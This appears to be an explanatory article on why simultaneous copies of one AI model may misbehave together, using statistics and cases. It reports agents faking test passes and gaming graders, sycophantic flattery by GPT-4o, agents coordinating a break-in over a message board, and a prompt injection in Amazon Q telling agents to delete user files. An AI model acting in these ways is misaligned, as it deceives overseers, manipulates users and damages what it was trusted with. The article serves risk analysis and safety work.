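# Correlated misbehavior across simultaneous copies of one AI model

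## What would it mean for copies of one model to misbehave independently?

Copies of one AI model show correlated misbehavior when they misbehave together more often than they would if their behavior were unrelated. A developer trains a model once, then runs many copies of it at the same time for many customers. If one copy deletes a customer's files or fakes a test result, the others may be about to do the same.

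A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 is a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. To use the model, a computer runs text through the weights and produces more text, which may be an answer, code, or a command for another program to carry out. Each running session is called an *instance*, or copy. All instances of a model have the same weights, but each has its own *context*, which is everything it has to work with: the developer's standing instructions, the task, the tools and files, and any messages from people or other agents.

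By default, nothing connects the sessions. An instance helping a student in Lisbon with an essay has no access to what another instance is doing to a bank's software in Toronto. This separation makes it seem plausible that copies would misbehave independently.

Misbehavior here means a harmful or forbidden action by an instance, whatever the reason. People often attribute misbehavior to the model ("the model lies about its work"), which leaves open whether every instance lies all the time or a few lie when they face an impossible deadline. The difference matters because a company with a few dishonest copies and a hundred thousand honest ones can have the honest ones check the rest, which is impossible if every copy is dishonest.

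### How many copies run at once

Software is easy to duplicate, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers can therefore spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Most of the public figures approach the number of copies sideways, through the hours that agents work or through what the hardware could support. ("Agent" is the usual word for an instance that uses tools and works for long stretches unsupervised.)

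The largest figures come from hardware projections. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of the memory chips that limit AI processor production to estimate how many processors the industry could build from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each could run. Counting each continuously running session as one agent, they estimate that tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models could run at once. They also express this capacity as the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week rather than 40, that equals roughly 33 million to 167 million sessions.

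That is an upper limit for the whole industry in the near future. Some of the hardware does not exist yet, some will be used for training and research, and several companies will share the rest. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye conservatively assume that a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers. The same fraction here would leave roughly 7 million to 33 million sessions across all the leading models.

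Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from late 2025, estimates about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A "digital worker" here is a quantity of text equal to one person's daily output, so the 7 million is not a count of sessions. A more useful input to the estimate is that ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day, or about 46,000 every second. If a reply takes ten seconds to write (an assumption, and a low one for models that reason at length), ChatGPT was writing over 400,000 replies at any given moment, not counting agents that run for hours. For a heavily used model in 2026, a cautious guess is hundreds of thousands of simultaneous copies, and a few million would not be surprising.

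AI companies already run many copies at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. On a 40-hour week, that is 240 agent-hours per employee, more than the 168 hours a single agent could run. The same study found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. So people don't see most of what the copies do as it happens.

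### Two places where chance comes in

Two instances with the same weights and the same context can behave differently because a model writes by *sampling*. At each step, the weights yield a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. For example, an instance may be stuck on a software test that keeps failing. At some point there may be a 97% chance that its next few words begin another honest repair, and a 3% chance that they begin an edit to the test itself, so that it passes with the bug still there. Everything the instance writes afterwards builds on the words drawn, so a single different draw can lead two identical instances to very different outcomes.

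Developers can turn this randomness down. At a setting of zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so two copies with the same context will produce the same text, except where small numerical differences between machines change the result. Even at normal settings, the random choices tend to vary the wording more than the approach. For example, *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a Cybernetic Forests essay on AI agents, describes how people who ask these models for a short story get similar stories, often about a man named Elias in a lighthouse.

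Chance affects whether an instance misbehaves in two ways. The first is through the context the instance receives. For example, one copy might get a routine request for a summary, while another gets a task with no solution and a tool that would let it cheat. The second is through sampling, the random selection of words in the instance's response to that context. Much of the confusion about AI risk figures comes from mixing up these two sources of chance.

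The *misbehavior rate* is the probability that an instance misbehaves, and it means little unless the contexts are specified. In an invented example, one session in a thousand involves an impossible coding task, and instances cheat in 20% of those sessions but in only one in 100,000 of the others. The *unconditional rate* is the average over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in real use. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 involve an impossible task and 20 of those end in cheating, while the other 99,900 add about one more case, so the unconditional rate is about 21 in 100,000. Quoting 20% as how often the model cheats would overstate this rate by a factor of nearly a thousand. The unconditional rate alone, however, doesn't show that almost all the cheating happens on impossible coding tasks.

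In this example, the task's impossibility is a *trigger*, a feature of the context that makes any instance exposed to it much more likely to misbehave.

### Coin tosses and a wrong map

The simplest way to think about many copies of a model is as many tosses of a heavily weighted coin. Each instance has the same small chance of misbehaving, and no instance's result affects another's. This picture assumes *independence*, which means that learning that one instance has misbehaved doesn't change the probability that another will.

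If a thousand people each toss a fair coin and take a wrong turn on heads, about 500 will go wrong, and rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. If a thousand drivers instead follow copies of one printed map, which has an even chance of showing a bridge in the wrong place, either all of them get lost or none do. Each person's chance of going wrong is one half in both groups, and both groups average 500 over many trips, but the number of lost drivers on any one trip is always 0 or 1,000. One coin tosser's wrong turn also gives you no information about the others, whereas if one driver gets lost because of the map, you know the other 999 will too.

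Copies of an AI model can share a trigger and still misbehave independently, unlike the drivers. If impossible tasks are scattered through the day, and each instance has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting one regardless of what the others are doing, then instances still cheat independently, at a rate of 21 in 100,000. This is true even though nearly every case has the same trigger. For the copies to fail together, something has to link them, which can happen in three ways.

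Copies may share a context. If a company gives 5,000 copies the same faulty instruction, all 5,000 start from the same error. Shared contexts are common in real use, since one person or firm often runs many copies on related work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, the heaviest 1% of OpenAI's internal daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires several agents running in parallel. Agents that one person has set to work on one project will often have the same files and instructions.

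Copies may also share a disposition that is fixed in the weights and that nobody knows about. Suppose a bag holds weighted coins, most of which almost never land heads and a few of which land heads half the time. Someone draws one coin, and a thousand people each toss it once. No toss influences another, but if five of the first ten land heads, we should expect many more heads among the remaining 990. Training a model is like drawing the coin. If training has produced a tendency to hide mistakes, every copy has it, including copies that never communicate and work on unrelated tasks.

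This last sort of dependence comes only from the observer's uncertainty about the model's true rate of misbehavior. Given the coin, the tosses are independent, and anyone who knew the true rate would learn nothing more about the other copies from watching one misbehave. But the dependence still matters to a developer, who has to forecast without knowing that rate.

The remaining possibility is that instances influence one another through messages, shared files or anything else one copy can write and another can read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI's agents did this when they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

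The remedy depends on which of these causes is responsible. Correcting a faulty instruction helps the copies that received it, and closing the message board stops copies from influencing each other through it. Neither changes a disposition in the weights, which every new copy will have from the start.

Correlation doesn't make the average outcome worse. Half the time the map is right and all thousand drivers arrive. Cybernetic Forests observes that a thousand agents can mean a thousand chances to catch a mistake or a "chance to make one mistake 1 ...". Which one happens depends on how much the copies have in common in the ways that affect that mistake.

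### From a test rate to a forecast

Developers and their critics often use pre-release tests to forecast how many times a deployed model will misbehave. The developer runs the model through a set of test tasks and counts the failures. If 2 runs in 10,000 end in misbehavior and the model will handle a million sessions a day, the forecast is 200 incidents a day. How much of that forecast depends on sessions misbehaving independently?

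The average number of incidents does not depend on whether the copies misbehave independently. If 2 in 10,000 is the unconditional rate, the long-run average is 200 incidents a day whether the copies fail one at a time or all at once. Tests can measure that rate only if their tasks resemble real use, in the right proportions, and tests built to provoke misbehavior deliberately do not. Independence affects how much the daily count varies. With independent copies, nearly every day would bring between 160 and 240 incidents. With copies that fail together, the same average could come from 99 days with no incidents and then 20,000 on the hundredth, after a software update exposes many instances to the same trigger. A team able to review 200 incidents a day could handle the steady flow but not the sudden 20,000. Judging by its records from the first 99 days, the model would appear safer than the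 tests had indicated.

Independence also affects how far to trust the test result. Ten thousand runs are weaker evidence if they cover only 100 scenarios, with 100 runs of each. The developer has then sampled the model's responses 10,000 times but its contexts only 100 times. If a trigger is present in one of every thousand real contexts, there is about a 90% chance that a random set of 100 scenarios does not contain it, and running each scenario another thousand times would not change that.

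Influence between copies is even harder to detect. Hammond and colleagues, who list "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures" among the risks of systems with many agents, complain that developers build and test their systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact. An instance tested alone can't exchange messages with other copies, so even a clean test record provides no evidence of how it would respond to a message from a copy that had already begun to misbehave.

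## How does correlation change the number and size of incidents?

When two copies of a model receive the same context x, each misbehaves with some probability θ(x). The copies sample their outputs independently, so the chance that both misbehave is θ(x)². For example, if copies cheat on a particular coding task 20% of the time, two copies working on that task will both cheat 4% of the time.

A developer making a forecast doesn't know which context will come up, and so has to average θ² over all contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs. Let E[ ] stand for this kind of average. The average of θ itself is the unconditional rate, p. The variance of θ, written Var(θ), measures how much the misbehavior rate differs from one context to another, and it equals E[θ²] − p². Rearranging gives:

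P(both misbehave) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Two independent copies would both misbehave with probability p², so the variance of θ is the extra risk of both misbehaving that comes from sharing a context. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same in every context.

This result comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum about a proposed way to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable. Several teams would independently write programs for the same task, and the computer would use the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee defined θ(x) as the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on input x. The programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for every team. Copies of an AI model are all the same program, but their words are chosen with some randomness, so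 one copy can fail on an input that another handles correctly, much as programs from different teams can.

They illustrate the point with a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

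The gap is far larger when θ is near zero in most contexts and high in a few. In the previous section's cheating example, one session in a thousand had an impossible task, and the model cheated in 20% of those sessions. They accounted for almost all the cheating, and the overall rate was 21 in 100,000. Two independent copies would both cheat about once in 23 million tries. Two copies that share a context would both cheat about once in 25,000 tries, roughly 900 times as often. If one of them has cheated, the task was probably impossible, so the chance that the other has cheated too is 19% rather than 0.021%.

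A low misbehavior rate therefore does not show that copies misbehave independently. Copies of the mostly honest model in this example are correlated if they share contexts, while copies of a model that cheated half the time in every context would be independent.

### Separate contexts

If each copy instead gets its own context, X₁ or X₂, drawn independently, the chance that both misbehave is the average of θ(X₁) × θ(X₂). Because the contexts are independent, this equals the product of the two averages, p × p, or p². The variance term drops out, so the copies misbehave independently however much θ varies.

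Copies' misbehavior is also uncorrelated once the context is known. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that separately written programs fail independently on any specified input, but their failures become dependent when they share an input picked at random. Likewise, someone who already knows that a task is impossible learns nothing about whether a second copy will cheat from seeing the first one do so.

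Popov and Littlewood also consider two programs built by different methods. The covariance of their failure rates then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Copies of one AI model that share a context can't complement each other this way, because whatever is hard for one copy is exactly as hard for the rest.

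Copies with separate contexts are therefore correlated only if the contexts are related (as when an outage makes thousands of tasks impossible on the same afternoon), the forecaster is unsure of θ, or the copies influence one another.

### From two copies to thousands

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), measures correlation among copies on a scale from 0 to 1. It is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p), the largest variance θ could have with average p. It equals 0 if θ never varies and 1 if θ is always either 0 or 1, in which case the copies that share a context either all misbehave or all behave. In the cheating example, ρ is about 0.19.

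Let N copies share a context, and count how many of them misbehave. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts, plus a covariance for every ordered pair of parts. Each copy contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding these up gives:

Var(count) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Correlation adds the part in square brackets. When ρ is 0.01, this part is barely above 1 for N = 2 but about 101 for N = 10,000.

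Dividing N by the same bracket gives the *effective number of instances*, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. This is how many independent instances would give as much information about the average as the correlated ones do. For 10,000 copies with a ρ of 0.01, it is 99. Adding more copies would hardly raise it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, here 100. For the same reason, a test that runs many copies through each scenario has wider error bars than it would if the copies were independent. The effective number measures only information about the average, and all 10,000 copies can still do damage.

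The same limit appears in averages of other kinds of behavior. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models as stock traders. It split the variance of the traders' average action into a part that shrinks as traders are added and a floor, ρσ², that doesn't (σ² is the variance for a single trader). To estimate the floor, the researchers gave seven different models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging over many such models therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones. These were different models making trades, so the figure can't be carried over to misbehavior by copies of one model, but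 it suggests that separate companies' models can have a lot in common.

The number of copies that share a context matters as much as ρ. If 10,000 copies worked in 100 unrelated groups of 100, with a ρ of 0.01 inside each group, the bracket would be about 2 instead of 101, and the effective number of copies would be about 5,000. A developer could get most of the benefit of independence by limiting how many copies any one instruction, file or update reached at once.

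### Ten incidents a day, three ways

If 10,000 copies run every day and each has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on a given day, there will be 10 incidents a day on average. But very different patterns of daily counts can produce that average.

If the copies are independent, the daily number of incidents has a standard deviation of 3.2, so most days have between 7 and 13 incidents. A day with none would occur about once every 22,000 days, or 60 years.

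Next, suppose that θ changes from day to day but is the same for all 10,000 copies on any one day. Statisticians often describe a changing rate with a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The daily count then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. An average rate of 0.001 and a ρ of 0.01 determine the curve. The mean is still 10 incidents a day, but the standard deviation is about 32. Roughly 63% of days have no incidents, and about one day in 40 has at least 100.

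Finally, suppose the copies misbehave only when a shared trigger reaches all of them, which happens on one day in 500 and sets off half the copies. The mean is again 10 incidents a day, but 499 of every 500 days have none and the other has about 5,000. Here ρ is about 0.5, and the effective number of instances is 2.

| | Independent copies | Daily rate varies (beta-binomial, ρ = 0.01) | Shared trigger, one day in 500 |
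|---|---|---|---|
| Average incidents per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 32 | 223 |
| Days with no incidents | 1 in 22,000 | 63% | 99.8% |
| Days with 100 or more | practically never | about 1 in 40 | 1 in 500 |
| Days with 1,000 or more | practically never | fewer than 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |

The values of ρ are invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents that share a base model or tools may fail in correlated ways, but says the evidence from deployed systems is limited.

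If each copy misbehaves on about one day in 1,000, a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 makes any given pair of copies 11 times as likely to misbehave on the same day as two independent copies would be. The multiple is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that a copy misbehaves on a given day, so for a given ρ it is largest when misbehavior is rare. Where errors are common, even a strong correlation produces a modest multiple. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that in a system of three AI agents studied by McDonnell and colleagues, joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as independence predicts, although the correlation was 0.612. A safety researcher who looks at only the multiple or only the correlation can easily misjudge how closely the copies are tied together.

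The beta-binomial distribution also describes a kind of contagion in which copies act one after another and each incident raises the chance of the next. Suppose the first copy has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving. If it does, the second copy's chance is 1.1%. The chance keeps rising with each incident and falls with each uneventful session. If these changes are the right size, the daily totals follow exactly the same distribution as when the copies share a changing rate and have no contact. An investigator therefore can't tell from daily counts alone whether copies are influencing each other or reacting to the same conditions, and would need to look at the order of events and at what each copy had read.

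The correlation ρ also doesn't determine how bad the worst day will be. Suppose that on all but one day in 25,000 the copies are independent, with slightly under 10 incidents a day, and that on the remaining day half of them misbehave. The average of 10 and the ρ of 0.01 are the same as in the beta-binomial example, but the worst day has 5,000 incidents instead of a few hundred. That day comes once in 68 years on average, so the records would almost certainly look like those of independent copies. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide, and preferred to work with the whole distribution of θ.

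### When one incident is enough, and when many must coincide

Correlation leaves the average at 10 incidents a day but changes how they are distributed. This can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on what a disaster requires.

If each of two copies misbehaves with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 2p minus the chance that both do. Anything that raises the chance that both misbehave, without changing p, therefore lowers the chance that at least one does by the same amount.

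If a single incident is enough for disaster, correlation lowers the risk on any given day. For example, once one copy has published a dangerous piece of information, it hardly matters whether a thousand others do the same. Independent copies would produce at least one incident on 99.995% of days, compared with 37% with the varying daily rate and 0.2% with the shared trigger. Someone who assumed independence would therefore badly overstate the daily risk.

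But the advantage may not last. A trigger with a 1-in-500 chance of occurring each day has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 500 days, and a 97% chance in five years. If a single incident would be catastrophic, bunching incidents mostly delays the catastrophe, unless the developer uses the extra time to find and remove the trigger.

If a disaster requires many copies to misbehave together, assuming independence understates the risk, often greatly. Suppose it takes 100 copies misbehaving on the same day to overwhelm a company's defenses. If the copies are independent and an average of 10 misbehave each day, this would effectively never happen. With the varying daily rate it happens about nine times a year, and with the shared trigger about once in 500 days. If it takes 1,000 copies, only the shared trigger remains a serious danger. The amount of correlation that should worry a developer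 therefore depends on how many failures the defenses can withstand.

A majority vote fails only when most of the voters fail together. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would fail more than 100,000 times less often than a single program. Because their failures are concentrated on the same inputs, the vote fails only about a hundred times less often. Getting its failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if they failed independently. If an input makes more than half of all programs fail, adding voters makes a wrong verdict on that input more likely. A company that has copies of one model vote on each other's work may have the same problem.

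### Harm that grows faster than the count

Disasters rarely have such a sharp threshold. More often, harm increases with the number of incidents, and the question is how quickly. If every incident does the same fixed amount of damage, correlation makes no difference to the expected total. If each additional incident on the same day does more damage than the last, correlation increases the expected harm. (If each does less, because the first has already done most of the damage, correlation reduces it. Mathematicians know the general rule as Jensen's inequality.)

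Suppose the harm on any day is proportional to the square of the number of incidents, so that 20 incidents are four times as bad as 10. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so expected daily harm is about 110 units for independent copies, 1,100 with the varying daily rate, and 50,000 with the shared trigger, although the number of incidents per year is the same in each case.

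A limit on how many incidents people can handle has a similar effect. Imagine a team that can investigate 20 incidents a day, twice the average, with no way of catching up later. If the copies were independent, the team would miss about one incident a year. With the varying daily rate, it would miss roughly 60% of all incidents, because most of them fall on very bad days. With the shared trigger, it would miss 99.6% and have nothing to do on most days, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the team was too large.

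Insurers face this problem when one event can cause many claims at once, and they call it accumulation risk. An insurer can pay 10 small claims a day from its premiums, but 5,000 on one day might bankrupt it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers currently limit their exposure to AI agents bluntly, by refusing to cover some shared failures, such as large outages at model suppliers, and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. In the paper's example, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost several trillion dollars in lost economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage.

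Trout and colleagues want insurers to estimate the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, as they already do for hurricanes. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to forecast incidents on a bad day as well as on an average one.

### One hidden bit

Correlation can also come from a disposition fixed in training, like the weighted coin drawn from a bag in the previous section. In the simplest case, a single hidden bit represents whether training went well (0) or badly (1). If the bit is 1, the base model and all its copies are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.

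Suppose there is a 1% chance that the bit is 1, that a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of its sessions, and that an aligned one never does. If 10,000 copies each run one session a day, the expected average is again 10 incidents a day, but there is a 99% chance of no incidents, today or ever, and a 1% chance of about 1,000 every day. The chance that any incident has occurred is still 1% after five years, whereas with a recurring trigger it rises over time.

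A developer might try to hedge by deploying several variants of the base model, each with slightly different further training. Let q be the chance that the base model is misaligned, and ε (epsilon) the chance that any one variant turns out the opposite way from the base. With many variants, the misaligned share will be about 1 − ε if the base is misaligned and about ε if it is aligned. Let the chance of catastrophe be the misaligned share raised to some power, η (eta). The overall chance of catastrophe is then:

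q(1 − ε)^η + (1 − q)ε^η

Plain copies of one model have an ε of zero, so the chance of catastrophe is q. Suppose q is 10% and the developer introduces variants with an ε of 10%. If η is 3, so that danger rises steeply as more variants are misaligned, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 7%. If η is 2, it falls only to 9%. But if η is 1/2, so that even a small misaligned minority is very dangerous, the chance rises to 38%.

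Variety helps if a few aligned variants can stop the rest, for instance by reporting their plans, but not if a few misaligned ones can do the damage alone. A single misaligned variant could, for example, copy secret files to an outside server.

The calculation understates how much variety could help because it assumes that a variant of a misaligned base model is as likely to be aligned as a variant of an aligned one is to be misaligned. Most base models in the example are aligned, so the variants raise the average misaligned share from 10% to 18%. That increase accounts for all of the added danger when η is 1. A developer who could make the variants differ without making them worse on average would lower correlation without increasing misalignment.

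### Correlation in the world and in the evaluator's mind

The hidden bit and the shared trigger both lead to many copies misbehaving at once, but they differ in what an evaluator could learn. The hidden bit's correlation, like that of the coin from the bag, is only in the evaluator's uncertainty, and evidence can remove it. In the example, a single day of real use would be enough, since 10,000 misaligned copies would practically never get through a day without an incident. (A model that misbehaved only in circumstances that had not yet come up would take much longer to expose.)

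With the shared trigger, the correlation comes from an event in the world, so an evaluator who knew everything about the model, including that this trigger sets off half the copies, would still not know whether it will arrive tomorrow. A long record without incidents is also weak evidence that no such trigger exists, because a trigger that arrives on one day in 500 has an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 100 days.

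Nuclear engineers distinguish these two kinds of correlation. When a power plant has several pumps of one type, a risk analyst usually estimates the failure rate for all of them from the same records. If the records are misleading, the estimate is wrong in the same direction for every pump. Squaring the best estimate then underestimates the chance that two pumps fail together, even if the pumps fail independently. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from an American research institute for the power industry, calls this the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. The mathematics is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, except that θ varies over the values the analyst considers plausible instead of over inputs.

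To allow for it, the analyst picks one plausible failure rate at random, uses it for every pump of that type, and calculates the risk. The analyst repeats this many times and averages the results. The correction can be large. If the analyst's uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a common choice for failure rates) whose 95th percentile is ten times its median, the chance that two pumps both fail is about seven times the square of the average rate.

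Accounting for the state-of-knowledge correlation usually makes little difference to the estimated risk for a whole nuclear plant. In several sample plant models, EPRI found that it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%, partly because many possible accidents don't depend on identical parts failing together. Physical causes that disable several similar parts at once tend to matter more, and analysts account for those separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still tells plant operators either to include the correlation or to justify leaving it out as negligible. Leaving it out would be harder to justify for a fleet of AI agents running on one model, because all the fleet's parts are identical.

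## Why would copies that never communicate fail at the same time?

Copies that have no contact can still fail together if the same trigger reaches many of them at once. This usually happens because they work on the same task, their developer changes all of them, something in the world affects them all, or they read the same material. How many then misbehave depends on how training has taught the model to respond to that trigger.

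### The same task

A company that builds a product on an AI model usually writes one set of instructions and reuses it in every session, filling in only the customer's name or question. This *prompt template* gives every copy the same wording. Shared tools and code have a similar effect. If a team sets 50 agents to work on a program with a test that no correct version can pass, each agent will eventually have to report the problem or fake a pass. Some tests of AI agents, including ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill, also contain unsolvable tasks.

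Many copies are likely to choose a fake solution. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, current AIs "routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks". For example, they write the expected answers directly into a program or play down problems in their work.

On some tasks, chance hardly affects whether a copy misbehaves. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in every run of one task, which asked it to speed up a training program, but in fewer than 1% of runs on a larger and more varied set of tasks. The runs were separate, so no copy could have learned to cheat from another. Someone who knew only that lower rate would have predicted that 20 copies working on the first task would probably not cheat even once.

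### A change to every copy

A faulty task affects only the copies assigned to it, but when a developer changes the model or its *system prompt* (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), the change affects everyone who uses the product.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update accidentally made GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time, *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality.

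According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early signs for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the fault reached every user within two days, but a single edit could also reduce the harm everywhere.

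The cause was in training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the notation of the previous section, the update raised θ(x), the misbehavior rate in context x, for many contexts at once. OpenAI did not publish rates from before and after the update, so the size of the increase is unknown.

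OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The new version did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy and released it. Running the same tests on more copies would not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy. A larger user trial might have strengthened the case for release, since people often give flattering answers a thumbs-up.

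### An event in the world

Copies can also start to fail together without any change to the model or its instructions. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis, which all run the same driving software, began to stop in the road. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

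According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice when its confidence is low. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service resumed by Sunday evening.

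The episode shows how a reasonable rule for one car can cause trouble in a fleet, although Waymo's software is a different kind of AI from a chatbot and stopping to ask for help is hardly misconduct. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages. This time the outage put a large part of the fleet in the same unusual situation. The cars all depended on the same staff, so each request for help lengthened the wait for the others, and the cars could delay one another without communicating.

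In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from recent cases of AI agents hacking outside systems that a safety property of a single agent often fails to carry over to a group. For language models, the equivalent of the power cut might be an outage at a cloud provider. Thousands of agents would lose the same tool within a minute, and each would have to decide whether to stop or look for a workaround.

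Waymo's fix was another central change, a software update that gives every car more information about regional outages. The update should make the next power cut easier to handle, but every car will also share any mistakes in it.

### Material that many copies read

Agents read web pages, manuals and other people's code as they work, and they sometimes treat what they read as instructions. An attacker can hide a command in a popular source, a technique known as *prompt injection*. Copies working for unrelated customers then encounter the same command when they read that source.

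In July 2025 an outsider added a malicious prompt to Amazon's Q coding assistant, with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the prompt in an official update to an extension with close to a million installations. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that no customer's resources were affected. Without that error, the prompt might have caused damage through a very large number of copies.

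The trigger can also get there without an attacker. In the same month, xAI's chatbot Grok took up extremist views from users' posts on the social network X. A mistake in a widely used manual could work the same way, for instance by leading every agent that follows it to switch off a security check.

How close together in time the copies fail depends on how the material reaches them. If it is on a web page, each copy sees it only when its work leads there, so the failures may be spread over weeks, and people may notice the early ones in time to remove the page. If it comes in an automatic update, it can reach most copies within hours.

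### How training makes a trigger wide or narrow

A trigger is *wide* if it appears in a large share of the contexts in which a model is really used, and *narrow* if it appears in few. Width depends partly on the model, because a feature of the context is a trigger only if the model has learned to respond to it badly. A failing software test is not a trigger for a model that has never learned to cheat. If a model has learned to cheat only when software tests fail, its trigger is fairly narrow. The trigger is much wider for a model that has learned to cheat whenever it expects someone to grade its work.

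Much of this learning happens in *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A habit can spread even if the grader does not reward it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simple simulation. Each possible action had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality, but kept the reward the same. Training made traits more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones.

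The researchers tracked these changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If models that try to guess what the grader wants tend to earn a little more reward, that behavior will spread without anyone asking for it.

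Suppose a coding agent can score well either by learning tricks specific to each type of task or by habitually working out what the grader will check and supplying it. The second strategy is called *reward-seeking*. It often produces good work, since good work usually scores well, but it may produce something else wherever the grader can be fooled. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make such traits more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. (An *environment* is a type of training task together with its grader.)

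*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, suggests why with a toy model. In each environment, the model can use either a local skill or reward-seeking. It improves faster at whichever it uses more, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. A local skill is of little use on other types of task, so adding new types does little to strengthen it. If reward-seeking carries over well, every added environment strengthens it. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still win out over local skills if there were enough different environments. It needed more environments when it started out rarer.

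The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills do. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve a reward-seeker's performance on it. One reader objected that reward-seeking may also have drawbacks, since a model might do better to practice the local skill if reward-seeking requires that skill anyway.

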